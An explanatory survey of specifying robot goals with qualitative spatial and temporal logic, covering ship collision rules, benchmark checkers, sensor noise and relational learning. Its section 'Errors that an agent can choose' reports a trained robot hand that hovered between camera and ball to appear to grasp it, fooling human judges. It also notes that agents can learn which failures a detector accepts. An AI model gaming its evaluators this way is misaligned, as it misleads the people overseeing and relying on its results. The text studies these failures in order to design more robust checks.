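A robot can satisfy a formula made only of prohibitions by doing nothing, and it can satisfy one made only of "eventually" conditions regardless of the damage it causes on the way, so most tasks need both kinds of condition.

Goals about order, duration and prohibitions don't require qualitative relations. For example, "always more than 5 cm from the edge" is a temporal formula about a distance. Temporal formulas differ from summed penalties, which can reward a robot for breaking a rule. Suppose a robot is meant to keep a jug on a tray, and loses 1 point for every second the task takes and 1 for every second the jug is off the tray. If moving the jug out of the way for two seconds saves five seconds, the robot gains 3 points by breaking the rule. Under a temporal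 formula that requires the jug to stay on the tray, the attempt fails, although temporal formulas can also have margin scores, which allow some trade-offs again.

### Sorting good throws from bad ones

One early use of such formulas was to select training data. In *Leveraging Qualitative Reasoning to Learning Manipulation Tasks*, Wolter and Kirsch (2015) combined spatial relations with temporal operators in a language called QSL (qualitative spatial logic) and applied it to simulated robots that learn to throw. In the learning experiment, five numbers define a throw: the elbow and wrist angles at the start and at the end, and the movement's duration.

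A robot that tries out such numbers will produce some attempts that are hardly throws at all. Wolter and Kirsch therefore wrote one formula for a proper throw, which they call the radius filter, and another for a throw to the front, the frontal filter. The robot then learned only from attempts that satisfied the chosen formula. To see how a formula can do this, consider one possible definition of a forward throw:

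InHand(ball) and eventually ( not InHand(ball) and always InFront(ball, robot) )

The ball starts in the hand. At some later moment it is out of the hand, and from then on it stays in front of the robot. Checking this takes little computation because throws are short. Three seconds of observation at 100 states per second gives 300 states.

Wolter and Kirsch report two sets of learning errors, A and B below. Each entry gives the mean absolute error, followed by the root mean square error, which weights large mistakes more heavily. Figures can be compared down a column but not between A and B.

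| Filter | Training throws | Errors A | Errors B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | 0.209 / 0.257 | 0.806 / 1.431 |
| Radius | 88 | 0.102 / 0.146 | 0.416 / 1.105 |
| Frontal | 125 | 0.222 / 0.268 | 0.016 / 0.028 |
| Both | 80 | 0.094 / 0.136 | 0.010 / 0.018 |

The radius filter halves both mean errors. The frontal filter slightly increases the mean error in A but divides the mean error in B by about 50. A few bad examples seem to cause most of the error in B, because the frontal filter removes only eight of the 88 throws left by the radius filter, and the mean error drops from 0.416 to 0.010.

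So the robot learned more accurately from half the data. If the filters also removed awkward cases from the test throws, the test became easier, which could account for some of the improvement. The experiment compares filtered with unfiltered data, not relations with distances, so a filter that measured where the ball landed might have done equally well.

Filtering the training data can also lead the planner to exploit the model's errors. A model trained only on forward throws can't be relied on to predict backward ones, and a planner searching for the throw with the best predicted result could pick a backward throw because the prediction is wrong. The planner's search therefore needs the same restriction. Wolter and Kirsch applied reasoning to the planner. According to Wolter's summary in *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning* (2016), they used inference about the effects of actions to change the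 distribution from which a randomized planner drew its candidates.

### Right of way at sea

Traffic rules are a harder test, because people wrote them for other people. Rule 14(a) of the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) requires two power-driven vessels that meet head-on or nearly head-on, with a risk of collision, to both turn to starboard (right) so that each passes on the other's port (left) side.

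In *SailAway*, Dylla, Frommberger and colleagues (2007) wrote this rule in OPRA, the calculus of points with directions, at resolution m = 4. The sectors are numbered anticlockwise from 0, the line dead ahead, to 15. Even numbers are lines 45° apart, and odd numbers are the areas between them. In the pair (i, j), i is the sector in which the first vessel sees the second, and j is the sector in which the second sees the first. The ideal manoeuvre is a short sequence of these pairs.

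| Relation | Position of each vessel as seen from the other | What both vessels do |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | dead ahead | turn to starboard |
| (1, 1) | less than 45° to port of dead ahead | keep their course |
| (3, 3) | between 45° and 90° to port | turn to port, back towards their old course |
| (4, 4) | directly to port | side by side, almost past |

Real vessels won't follow this ideal sequence exactly. The relation (0, 0) holds only when each vessel is precisely on the other's line, and a slight difference in speed can turn (3, 3) into (3, 4) instead of (4, 4). Dylla and colleagues therefore used a neighbourhood graph, which links two relations when continuous movement can turn one directly into the other. They added the neighbours of the relations in the sequence to the rule, with actions that lead back towards the sequence. The rule ends only when at least one vessel has the other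 behind its port beam, as in (5, 3), (3, 5) or (5, 5), so that the two cannot return to a dangerous position.

The neighbours also define "nearly head-on", but broadly. They include (1, 15), where the first vessel sees the second up to 45° to port, and the second sees the first up to 45° to starboard. Two vessels in this relation may be on courses almost at right angles. Most people would call that crossing, which the COLREGs treat separately, but under the formal rule both vessels must turn to starboard. A higher resolution would help, because with m = 16 each area spans 11.25° instead of 45°.

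"Risk of collision" also needed a definition. In a second paper, *SailAway*, Wolter, Dylla and colleagues (2008) applied the rules whenever vessels came closer together than a preset safety distance, so the relational rule begins to apply at a measured threshold.

Their program controlled all the vessels in a simulation of open sea, with six types of rule for four classes of vessel. It saw the whole scene from above and worked as follows:

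1. For each pair of vessels, it looked up the actions that the rules permit and the relations to which they could lead.
2. It wrote those relations as a constraint network for the whole scene.
3. It searched for a consistent choice of one relation per pair.
4. It gave each vessel the action that leads to the chosen relations.

The second and third steps are necessary because each rule covers only two vessels, and actions that suit each pair separately may conflict. The simulated vessels generally avoided collisions, but Wolter and colleagues found that several vessels could end up with no permitted action.

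### Rules as formulas, and rules that clash

The *SailAway* rules are sequences of relations with actions attached. Kreutzmann, Wolter and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Safe Navigation by Formalizing Navigation Rules*, moved to a full spatio-temporal logic. Here is Rule 12(a)(i), for sailing vessels with the wind on different sides, in a slightly simplified notation:

( Sailboat(X) and Sailboat(Y)
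and Approaching(X, Y) and Approaching(Y, X)
and possibly Collision(X, Y)
and WindOn(X, port) and WindOn(Y, starboard) )
→ ( GiveWay(X) and KeepCourse(Y) )

"Possibly" means that a continuous change of relations could lead to a collision. The conditions before the arrow can refer only to the present, the past and what might happen, so that an observer can always tell whether the rule applies. The instructed behaviour after the arrow must not refer to the past.

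The rule has to hold for every pair of vessels. Kreutzmann and colleagues write that they join its copies for different pairs with "or", which must be a slip for "and". With "or", a single pair to which the rule doesn't apply would make the whole formula true, whatever the other vessels did.

"Until" has a trap of its own. Rule 13(d) obliges an overtaking vessel to keep clear of the other until it is finally past and clear. The obvious translation is

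KeepClear(X, Y) until PastAndClear(X, Y)

The standard "until" requires the second condition to come true at some point. A vessel that begins to overtake and then drops back would therefore violate the formula, even if it kept clear throughout. To allow this case, the translation needs the added clause "or always KeepClear(X, Y)".

Kreutzmann and colleagues propose three uses for the formulas. A program can check the formulas against radar records of vessels' movements, and if a rule was broken, the counterexample shows which vessel broke it. A route planner can discard any partial route that breaks a rule. Engineers can also test the rules for contradictions and gaps.

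The evidence for monitoring comes from a small model warehouse, not from ships. A robot there watched boxes move, and the program matched what it saw against formulas for warehouse processes. Wolter gives one for the arrival of goods, which amounts to

In(goods, entrance) and eventually ( In(goods, buffer) and eventually In(goods, storage) )

The robot could see where a box was, but it couldn't directly observe that the box was absent from every other place. The program inferred this from background knowledge, for example that a box in the buffer is not at the entrance.

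Kreutzmann and colleagues also tested the rules for contradictions. Sailing textbooks recommend a manoeuvre for each kind of meeting between two vessels, but these recommendations can conflict when there are three. In their example, one vessel must both give way and keep its course, while another must turn both to port and to starboard. Their program found this conflict from the rules alone and drew the example. They leave open which rule should prevail.

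A crew uses judgment to handle such conflicts and to interpret words like "nearly". An automatic vessel needs both settled in advance, and this work is still going on. Austel, Wetzig and Westphal (2026) observe in *Formal specification of COLREG steering and sailing rules* that rules which once instructed experienced people are becoming technical requirements for machines.

### Checking events in robot tasks

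Robot benchmarks have begun to check what happens during a task as well as how it ends. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests seven general-purpose AI agents that control a simulated robot arm. The checker needs only predicates on the final state for many tasks, but for others it also records events.

| Task | What the checker looks for along the way | What a check of the final state would accept |
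|---|---|---|
| Rotate three bowls among four plates | no bowl ever touches the table, and the four moves happen in order | bowls parked on the table |
| Pour sauce over a pan twice | two separate pours, and no third | any number of pours, or none |
| Hammer in a nail | the hammer touches the nail before the nail's movement counts | a nail pushed in with the gripper |
| Put the heaviest of three identical mugs in a bin | the robot has lifted each mug | a lucky guess |

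The bowl rule is an "always" formula. The hammer rule is an "until" formula, which requires the nail to stay out until the hammer touches it. This rule constrains only the order of events, so a robot could satisfy it by tapping the nail once with the hammer and then pushing it in with the gripper.

A record of events is also only as accurate as the predicates used to produce it. The pour counter uses the bottle's height, its tilt and its position relative to the pan, so it would count pours from an empty bottle. In a task of putting a tube in a rack, the checker requires the tube to be moving at no more than 0.08 m per second, instead of requiring it to stay in place for a time. This excludes a tube that is moving quickly through the right position, but a one-second hold would also exclude a tube that slows for an instant and then tips over.

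Prohibitions can make a task much harder. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the seven agents, completed none of the four bowl moves in any of its three attempts. After seeing a video of a successful attempt, it completed all four every time. The solution is to use the empty plate as temporary storage, which the instruction doesn't mention.

Diao and colleagues hid the checkers from the agents and did not train the agents against them, so these results show how well agents follow such rules but do not show how readily agents exploit them.

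### Leaving everything else as it was

An agent can also spoil what it has already achieved. Diao and colleagues divided the five hardest tasks into 20 stages and examined why agents failed. Their percentages imply that GPT-6 Astra failed 17 of the stages it reached, and that nine of these failures involved interference between stages. The agent either put an object where it blocked a later step or disturbed something that was already right. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had no such failures, but they completed only three and four stages out of 60 opportunities, so they had little to disturb.

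These figures cover only things that matter to the task. Nobody counted damage to objects that the goal doesn't mention. In a relation calculus, a rule against such damage is easy to write. For every pair of objects A and B that the goal leaves out,

relation of A to B at the end = relation of A to B at the start

If a goal specifies three of the 45 pairs among ten objects, a program can add the conditions for the other 42 automatically. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. Suppose the tray stands on a table with a few other objects, and the cup starts on a coaster beside the tray.

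| What happens | Relation before and after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A knife that touched a plate ends up 1 mm away from it | EC, then DC | rejected |
| The robot moves the cup from its coaster to the tray | cup and coaster: NTPP, then DC | rejected |
| The robot pushes a vase 40 cm, to within a millimetre of the table's edge | NTPP both times | accepted |
| The robot knocks the vase over in the middle of the table | NTPP both times | accepted |

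The rule is too strict in the first two cases and too weak in the others. In the second case it makes the goal impossible, because the cup must be inside the tray and stay inside the coaster's outline, while the coaster must stay apart from the tray. Composing these relations reveals the contradiction before the robot moves.

To remove the contradiction, it is better to drop only the conditions that conflict with the goal than to exempt every object the goal mentions. With a full exemption, the robot could put the cup down on a biscuit that is on the tray. The cup can be on the tray and still be apart from the biscuit, so that condition stays. The author may still have to choose which condition to drop. Dropping the one on cup and coaster lets the robot lift the cup off the coaster, while dropping the one on tray and coaster lets it put the coaster on the tray with the cup still on top. Either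 choice removes the contradiction, and the calculus gives no reason to prefer one.

Timing raises a similar problem. If the rule applies only at the end, the robot can drop a phone and put it back cracked. If the rule begins with "always", the robot can't even move a napkin aside for a moment. A rule that applies only at the end also gives the robot a reason to take a vase back from a guest who picks it up. The person who wrote the rule wants the robot not to cause changes, but relations between positions don't record who caused them.

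Distances have an advantage over relations in handling side effects. A displacement penalty, like the one in the tests of GEM, is rightly small when the knife moves a millimetre and large when the vase moves 40 cm. However, a robot may accept the penalty to finish sooner. A temporal formula can rule this out and still use distances, for example by requiring every object that isn't part of the goal to stay within 5 cm of where it started and every vase to stay upright.

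## Reading relations from noisy sensors

A simulator gives a success checker the exact position of every object, but a real robot has to estimate positions, usually from camera images, and its estimates contain errors. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, lists true-or-false checks of the final state as a method for simulation only. According to the survey, rule-based checks can give strong guarantees, but only if the estimates they depend on are accurate.

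*QSRlib*, by Gatsoulis, Alomari and colleagues, describes growing interest in qualitative spatial relations as a way to abstract from noisy video. For most positions this works because a relation ignores small differences, but near a boundary a small error can change the relation from true to false.

### Errors near a boundary

Suppose a camera measures the cup's x coordinate with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 cm. The cup has a radius of 4 cm, so it crosses the tray's left edge when its centre is less than 4 cm from that edge.

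| True x | Situation | Chance that the reading puts the cup on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | on its target | 0.003% |
| 6 cm | 2 cm clear of the edge | 2.3% |
| 5 cm | 1 cm clear of the edge | 16% |
| 4.5 cm | 0.5 cm clear of the edge | 31% |
| 3 cm | overhangs by 1 cm | 16% |

The last row is a false acceptance, and the others are false rejections.

A distance term doesn't have this weakness, because its error is about 1 cm almost everywhere and changes the score only slightly. A robot can still rank two positions wrongly. If one position is 5 cm from the target and another is 6 cm away on the same side, independent readings reverse their order 24% of the time, but the wrongly preferred position is only 1 cm farther from the target.

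However, a distance goal with a tolerance also has a boundary. With the jug on its target and the cup at y = 15, the three tray relations hold when the cup's x is between 4 and 12. A target at x = 8 with a tolerance of 4 cm allows the same positions, so errors in x affect both goals equally. With a tolerance of 2 cm, even a cup exactly on its target fails the check 4.6% of the time.

A goal tolerates noise if its goal set is wide, however the goal is written. Relational goals often have wide goal sets, but some are narrow. For example, requiring the whole cup to be in the W tile of the jug leaves the cup's centre only 1 cm to spare on either side. If the error in y is also 1 cm, a cup exactly level with the jug fails that test 32% of the time.

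### Stopping at the first success

A robot that stops as soon as a relation appears to hold will often stop where the readings are least reliable. Suppose it pushes the cup onto the tray from the left, 1 cm at a time, and takes a new reading after each push. The cup still overhangs when its centre is at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 cm. There is a 36% chance that at least one of those four readings exceeds 4 cm, in which case the robot leaves the cup hanging over the edge. If it pushes 0.25 cm at a time, the chance rises to 85%, because it takes 16 readings while the cup overhangs and any of them could mistakenly exceed 4 cm.

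If the robot adds a safety margin by waiting for a reading above 6 cm, the two figures fall to 0.6% and 3%. A distance goal with a tolerance of 2 cm already has this margin, since it also waits for a reading above 6 cm. This is an advantage of putting a target in the middle of the safe area. An author who prefers relations has to add the margin, and then gives up the good positions between 4 and 6 cm.

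Wan and colleagues describe how to choose the margin using conformal prediction. Engineers compare estimates with known outcomes, record the errors, and use a high quantile of them as the margin. In the example, 95% of readings overestimate x by less than 1.64 cm, so a checker that requires a reading above 5.64 cm will accept an overhanging cup on at most 5% of readings. The guarantee depends on later errors resembling the recorded ones, so it can fail if the robot moves to a part of the table with worse light.

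Another option is to average several readings. The average of nine independent readings of the same position has an error of a third of a centimetre, which reduces the chance of misreading the cup at x = 5 from 16% to 0.13%. But averaging doesn't correct for a badly calibrated camera that places every object 1 cm too far to the right.

### Many relations at once

Errors also accumulate across a goal. If a program reads each of nine predicates correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it reads all nine correctly 83% of the time (0.98⁹). A robot that has finished the task will therefore fail the check on about one attempt in six. To read all nine correctly 98% of the time, the program would need 99.8% accuracy on each predicate.

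A conjunction makes false acceptance less likely in a single reading. If one of the nine relations fails, the checker accepts the state only if it misreads that relation and reads the other eight correctly. The probability of this is 0.02 × 0.98⁸, or 1.7%. But if the checker declares success the first time all nine appear to hold, it has an 82% chance of accepting the same bad state at least once in 100 independent readings. Requiring the relations to hold for a full second largely removes this problem, but also makes a noisy checker reject more good states.

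### Relations that hold only at exact contact

Like "meets" in the block algebra, EC, TPP, TPPi and EQ need a tolerance because they hold only when boundaries meet exactly. If the cup touches the jug, the true gap between them is 0, but about half the readings will show a small gap (DC), about half will show a small overlap (PO), and almost none will show exactly 0.

Since a solid cup and jug cannot overlap, a detector could report contact whenever the measured gap is below some threshold. With a measurement error of 1 cm in the gap, no threshold works well:

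| Threshold | Touching objects that it reports as touching | Objects 2 cm apart that it reports as touching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 69% | 7% |
| 1 cm | 84% | 16% |
| 2 cm | 98% | 50% |

The threshold makes the relation depend on distance again. If the threshold is 2 cm, a robot whose goal is EC(cup, jug) can stop with a gap of nearly 2 cm, just as it could under a distance goal with that tolerance. Success checkers in robot benchmarks contain many such thresholds. Chiatti and colleagues, whose framework is for a robot that inspects offices, include distances in their definitions of the relations. Two objects touch if the smallest distance between them equals D, the smallest distance at which the robot's map treats two points as different. They are close if the smallest distance between them is at most a chosen threshold T.

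QSRlib is a toolkit that converts the positions and bounding boxes supplied by a tracking program into relations from several calculi, including RCC, cardinal directions, the block algebra and QTC. It runs within the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for robots, and has processed camera input at more than 20 frames per second. It complements GQR and SparQ, which compose relations but do not extract them from sensor data.

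QSRlib's users can set how far apart two regions must be before they count as disconnected. Gatsoulis and colleagues also point out that RCC-5 is often more useful than RCC-8 in computer vision, because noise makes judgments about touching unreliable. RCC-5 avoids these judgments, which a camera cannot make, but errors still occur at the boundaries between its remaining relations. A cup at x = 5 still appears to cross the edge 16% of the time. An author who cares about contact, for instance because the jug is hot, also cannot specify it in RCC-5. A pressure sensor would be better for that purpose than a coarser or finer calculus.

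### Smoothing a sequence of readings

When an object stays near a boundary, its relation may change back and forth from frame to frame. A group at the University of Leeds studied this in video, where the bounding boxes that a tracker draws around objects jitter even if the objects are still. Sridhar (2010), in *Unsupervised Learning of Event and Object Classes from Video*, replaces the direct test for overlap with a measure of separation between two boxes:

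δ = (gap − overlap) ÷ diagonal of the smaller box

The gap is the diameter of the smallest circle that touches both boxes when they are separate, and the overlap is the diameter of the largest circle that fits inside their intersection. Seen from above, the cup's box measures 8 by 8 cm and has a diagonal of 11.3 cm. When the cup and jug are on their targets, their boxes are 4 cm apart, so δ is 4/11.3, or 0.35. For the cup and the tray, δ is 0 when the cup touches the tray from outside, −0.35 when half of the cup is over the tray, and −0.71 when all of it is.

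δ is −0.71 wherever the cup is inside the tray, so it cannot distinguish TPP from NTPP. Sridhar uses only three relations: separate, partly overlapping and part of. *From Video to RCC8* (Sridhar, Cohn and Hogg, 2011) adds further distances between combinations of the two regions and shows that together they distinguish all eight RCC-8 relations. For example, the distance from the cup to the area outside the tray is zero for TPP and positive for NTPP. With these distances, a program can compute both whether a relation holds and how clearly.

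Both works then use a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which a sequence of unseen states produces a sequence of noisy measurements. In Sridhar's version, the unseen states are the true relations and the measurements are the values of δ:

1. Hand-labelled video provides a curve for each relation, which gives the likelihood of each value of δ when that relation holds.
2. The same video provides the probability of each change of relation between one frame and the next. The neighbourhood graph rules out some changes, so two objects cannot go from separate to one inside the other without partly overlapping first.
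3. The program finds the sequence of relations that is most probable given all the measurements.

A made-up example shows why this stops flicker. Suppose that only two relations are possible, and that a relation stays the same between frames with probability 0.98 and changes with probability 0.02. If one frame in a long run of "part of" looks like "partly overlapping", accepting it requires two changes, one there and one back. Two changes are (0.98 ÷ 0.02)², or 2,401, times less likely than none, so the program ignores the frame unless its measurement is more than 2,401 times as likely under "partly overlapping" as under "part of". If the overlap lasts for several frames, these ratios are multiplied together. When each frame's ratio is 3, the program ignores an overlap of seven frames (3⁷ = 2,187) but reports one of eight (3⁸ = 6,561).

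Sridhar tested the model on video of ground crews servicing aircraft, using only segments in which a relation changed. Averaged over ten random divisions of the data, the model recovered the exact sequence of relations in 85.7% of test segments, compared with 42.8% for testing directly for intersection. The timing was less accurate. In segments where the model got the sequence right, its relations overlapped in time with the hand-labelled ones by 68.1% on average, compared with 33.4% for the direct test. Timing errors of that size matter for a goal that requires a relation to hold for a set time.

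Smoothing also improved the later step of discovering events. In *Discovering an Event Taxonomy from Video using Qualitative Spatio-temporal Graphs*, Sridhar, Cohn and Hogg (2010) used a program to search about 12 hours of similar video for recurring patterns of relations, without telling it what the events were. They then counted how many known events it had found.

| Event | Without the model | With the model |
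|---|---|---|
| Unloading | 51% | 73% |
| Passenger bridge attaches and detaches | 66% | 83.3% |
| Towing vehicle attaches to the plane | 83.3% | 100% |

Both experiments compare smoothed relations with unsmoothed ones. They don't show that relations cope with noise better than distances, because smoothing estimated positions would also improve a distance term.

Smoothing can also hide real events. With the example's made-up numbers, a jug could slide partly off the tray for seven frames, or 0.35 seconds at 20 frames per second, without being detected as breaking a rule that it must always stay inside. A robot that trains on smoothed readings could learn to keep its violations short. Because the model uses later frames to interpret earlier ones, it is better for checking a recording than for deciding when a robot should stop.

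### Using what the calculus rules out

The neighbourhood graph is useful even without a statistical model. If a hand hides the cup for a few frames, or the cup moves quickly, the camera may record a jump between two relations that are not neighbours. QSRlib detects such jumps, and a program can then insert the missing relations or discard the reading. Inserting them helps enforce prohibitions. If the outlines of two objects are DC in one frame and PO in the next, they must have been EC in between, although no frame shows it. The graph cannot reveal a touch that begins and ends between two frames.

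*Temporal Sequences of Qualitative Information* gives RCC-8 one graph for regions that can change size and another for regions of constant size. A cup stays the same size, but its outline in a camera image grows as the cup approaches the camera, so a program that works with image outlines needs the first graph.

Composition can also expose errors. If several detectors report relations that cannot all be true, at least one report is wrong. But this works only when the reports come from different sources. If a program computes the relations exactly from one set of estimated outlines, they are always consistent, even when the outlines are inaccurate, because the outlines satisfy all of them.

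### Two thresholds, or a probability

A simpler way to reduce flicker is to use separate thresholds for entering and leaving a relation, as a thermostat does. Suppose the cup rests at x = 4.5 cm. With a single threshold at 4 cm and 20 independent readings per second, the output changes about 8.5 times a second. If the program instead starts reporting "inside" after a reading above 6 cm and stops reporting it only after a reading below 2 cm, the output changes about once every four seconds.

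The drawback is that the verdict depends on earlier readings. A cup that was well inside the tray and slid back to x = 3.5 overhangs by half a centimetre, but it still counts as inside until a reading falls below 2 cm. The goal's author can avoid counting overhanging cups as inside by putting both thresholds on the safe side of the boundary, for example at 8 and 6 cm, but this rejects more cups that are inside.

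A program can also report how likely it is that a relation holds. If all positions were equally likely beforehand, a reading of 5 cm gives an 84% probability that the cup is clear of the left edge, and a reading of 6 cm gives 98%. The author can then choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For a glass cup, the author might require 99%, which means a reading of at least 6.33 cm. QSRlib similarly allows the boundaries of distance bands such as "near" and "far" to overlap, and uses a Gaussian model to decide between them.

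Fuzzy relations look similar, but their degrees measure how well a word fits, not sensor error. For example, "close" might hold to a degree of 0.7 even when the robot knows the distance exactly.

If a designer uses such probabilities as a reward, the relation becomes graded, and the robot earns more reward by moving the cup away from the edge. Unlike adding distances, multiplying the probabilities still limits how far one object can compensate for another. If the probability that the jug is inside the tray is only 16%, the whole goal scores at most 0.16, wherever the robot puts the cup.

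### Errors that an agent can choose

Random errors don't depend on what would benefit the robot, but the robot that stops at the first favourable reading selects errors in its favour. Training can make this selection much stronger. An agent that tries thousands of behaviours and keeps those that score well may find one that misleads its judge every time.

In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and others, which Krakovna and colleagues describe, people watched a simulated robot hand and judged its attempts to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The people's judgments were used to train a reward model, which was used to train the agent, so their mistake became part of what the agent learned to pursue.

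None of the remedies for noise would have helped. The misleading image was steady, so averaging or smoothing frames would only have increased confidence in the wrong verdict. A relation between outlines in the image would also have failed, because the hand's outline overlapped the ball's, and so would a distance measured in the image, which would have been close to zero. A second camera at the side or a reliable depth estimate would have shown the gap and prevented the error, whether the goal was specified as a relation or a distance.

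Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, increasingly replace human judges. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 failure detectors of this kind on 2,197 recorded attempts at robot tasks from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector recognizes, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.77. Models specially trained to detect robot failures did worse than the general-purpose models they started from.

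Accuracy depended mostly on whether an object's visible movement showed that an attempt had succeeded. The detectors were close to their best possible performance when it did, and close to guessing when success depended on contact. No detector scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact. This fits the difficulty with EC. However, the detectors judged whole attempts, not individual relations, and Navasardyan and colleagues did not compare the detectors with measured distances.

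A detector that scores 0.77 can still accept more failures than successes. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the detector is right about 77% of the successes and 77% of the failures. It accepts about 15 successes and 18 failures, so 54% of the attempts it accepts are failures. At 60% accuracy, that share rises to 73%. These errors arise even if the robot has never trained against the detector, and a robot that does train against it can also learn which failures it accepts.

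## Planning and learning with relational goals

A robot that can tell whether a spatial relation holds also needs a way to bring it about. If it has a model of what its actions do, it can plan. Otherwise it can learn by trial and error, either from a reward that depends only on whether the relation holds or from one that rises as the relation comes closer to holding. The second kind usually makes learning easier, but it requires a measurement, often a distance.

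### Planning with two solvers

A symbolic planner needs a specification of which relations must hold before each action and which ones the action changes. It can then find a sequence such as "pick up the cup, put it on the tray" without using coordinates. A geometric solver has to find a position for the cup, a grip and a path for the arm. If no motion works, the symbolic planner searches for another plan. Wan and colleagues call this arrangement task and motion planning.

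Suppose the jug, which has a radius of 5 cm, stands in the middle of the 30 cm tray, and the robot has to put a teapot of radius 7 cm inside the tray and apart from the jug. The relations are consistent, but the teapot doesn't fit. Its centre must be more than 7 cm from every edge, which keeps it within 11.3 cm of the jug's centre, but the two centres must be more than 12 cm apart. The geometric solver finds no position, so the symbolic planner adds an action that moves the jug. With the jug at (6, 6), the teapot fits at (20, 20).

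Setting a table also involves timing and resources, for instance when a robot with one free hand has to bring several things in a certain order. Mansouri and Pecora (2016), in *A robot sets a table*, argue for hybrid reasoning, which combines different types of knowledge. They use a meta-CSP, a search for ways to resolve conflicts between several sets of constraints, such as spatial and temporal constraints. They also point out that a robot has to reason while it acts, so computing with the models needs to be fast. Westphal and colleagues (2011) used qualitative spatial reasoning to guide a planner for manipulation.

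A planner doesn't train on a reward, so it has no training signal to exploit, and it can report that it found no plan. But it may choose a state that the author dislikes. If the cup starts to the left of the tray and the planner minimizes movement, the plan stops as soon as the cup's centre is more than 4 cm inside the tray's left edge, with its rim barely inside. A target at x = 8 would have moved the cup 4 cm further. The planner also depends on a list of actions and their effects, which people usually write and maintain by hand.

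### Relations that describe the state

Some research on learning with qualitative relations used them to describe the robot's surroundings but not to specify its goal. In *A Qualitative Representation of Structural Spatial Knowledge for Robot Navigation*, Frommberger (2006) trained a simulated robot to find a particular wall in an office where every wall had its own colour. One version of the robot detected only the colours at seven angles. Another also received a relational description of which walls crossed the regions in front of it, behind it and to its sides.

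After 15,000 training episodes, the first version had collided 21,388 times. The most successful relational version, which shared what it learned between places with the same relations, had collided 7,929 times. It could also find its way around an unfamiliar building without collisions. But colours don't indicate how close a wall is, so measured distances to the walls might have helped just as much.

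*Qualitative case-based reasoning and learning* (Homem, Santos and colleagues, 2020) compares learning from qualitative relations with learning from numerical measurements. A simulated footballer learned when to dribble and when to shoot, with a reward of +100 for scoring, −500 for failing to score and −0.1 for each action. The qualitative description of the field used eight directions and six bands of distance. Against a defender and a goalkeeper, standard reinforcement learning on numerical measurements scored in 40.6% of attempts, and learning on the qualitative description scored in 47.6%. Adding a memory of past situations raised this to 52.3%. The program found similar situations in memory by counting the steps in the neighbourhood graph between each object's present and remembered positions.

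In both studies, the goal was a particular wall or a ball in the net, so a poor spatial relation could make the robot act badly but couldn't make a failure count as success. The results therefore support using relations to describe states, but provide no evidence about using them to specify goals.

### Three blocks and nine predicates

Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, used spatial relations to specify the goal itself. Their agent, DECSTR, controls a simulated arm and three blocks. Its goals use two predicates, "close", which applies to three pairs of blocks, and "above", which applies to six because the order matters. This gives nine true-or-false values with 2⁹ = 512 combinations, of which 35 are physically possible, including stacks and pyramids. DECSTR rewards itself only when all nine values match its goal,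 so a goal with the red block on the green one must also specify whether the blue block is close to, above or below each of them.

An agent that moves at random rarely builds a stack, so DECSTR needs help. One aid is hindsight replay. An attempt that fails to reach its goal still ends in some configuration, and the agent can learn from the attempt as if that configuration had been the goal. Another is a curriculum, a method of choosing which goals to practise. DECSTR divides the configurations it has seen into five groups and practises each group with a probability proportional to

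(1 − C) × |LP|

where C is its recent success rate on the group and LP is how much that rate has changed. It therefore spends little time on goals that it has mastered or on ones where it is making no progress. After an initial period, 30% of training episodes also began with blocks already stacked, and half began with a block in the gripper. DECSTR learned to reach all 35 configurations, and did significantly worse without the curriculum or the helpful starts.

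Akakzia and colleagues also trained a version with target coordinates as goals. For each configuration, a program chose a position for every block, and the agent received a reward of 1 for each block in place. This version learned faster, reaching 95% success after 708,000 episodes, compared with 1,238,000 for DECSTR. But DECSTR moved the blocks 26 cm less in total and finished 13 steps sooner, on average, because it could use whichever suitable arrangement was easiest to reach. The two versions differ in their rewards as well as their goals, so the relational goals didn't necessarily cause DECSTR's slower learning. Akakzia and colleagues attribute it to the sparser learning signal.

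In a second stage, another network learned to turn instructions such as "get red above green" into configurations. DECSTR carried out 89% of instructions at the first attempt and 99% within five. After a failure, it could try a different configuration that also fitted the instruction. However, a configuration that fits the instruction may not be what the user wanted. Told to put red close to green, DECSTR might build a pyramid even if the user wanted the blue block left alone. When the network had to produce target coordinates instead of relations, it found at most 6% of the suitable configurations, compared with at least 90% for relations. One possible reason is that its training minimized squared error, which favours averages, and the average of two suitable positions can be unsuitable. For example, averaging a position to the left of a jug with one to the right would put a cup on top of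 the jug.

### Five blocks: relations against target positions

Akakzia and Sigaud (2022), in *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks*, compared the two kinds of agent more closely, using five blocks. With five blocks, the same two predicates give 30 true-or-false values, and about 75,000 of the more than a billion combinations are physically possible. Both kinds of agent earned reward for each correct block, which removes one difference between DECSTR and the agent it was compared with.

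| | Relational goals | Target positions |
|---|---|---|
| When a block counts as correct | all predicates that involve it match the goal | it is within a set range of its target |
| Test goals | 264 in 11 classes, including pyramids and pairs of stacks | 120 in 5 classes, from no stack to a stack of five |
| Extra help in training | none | a curriculum, and stacked blocks at the start of a fifth of episodes |
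| Average success of the best agents | about 75% | about 75% |
| Main weakness | stacks of four and five | no complete mastery of all classes at once |

The two averages happen to match because the test sets contain different mixes of goals. If the relational agents failed completely on two of their 11 classes, they must have averaged about 92% on the other nine to reach 75% overall. Three of the five classes in the position test are stacks of three or more, so that test has a larger share of hard goals.

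The difference in how much help the agents needed is more informative. Agents with target positions levelled off at about 50% without the stacked starts. Without the curriculum, their results became unstable, and they forgot how to build stacks of three or more. The relational agents needed neither aid. They practised configurations they had already come across, whereas the position agents knew from the start that stacks were possible.

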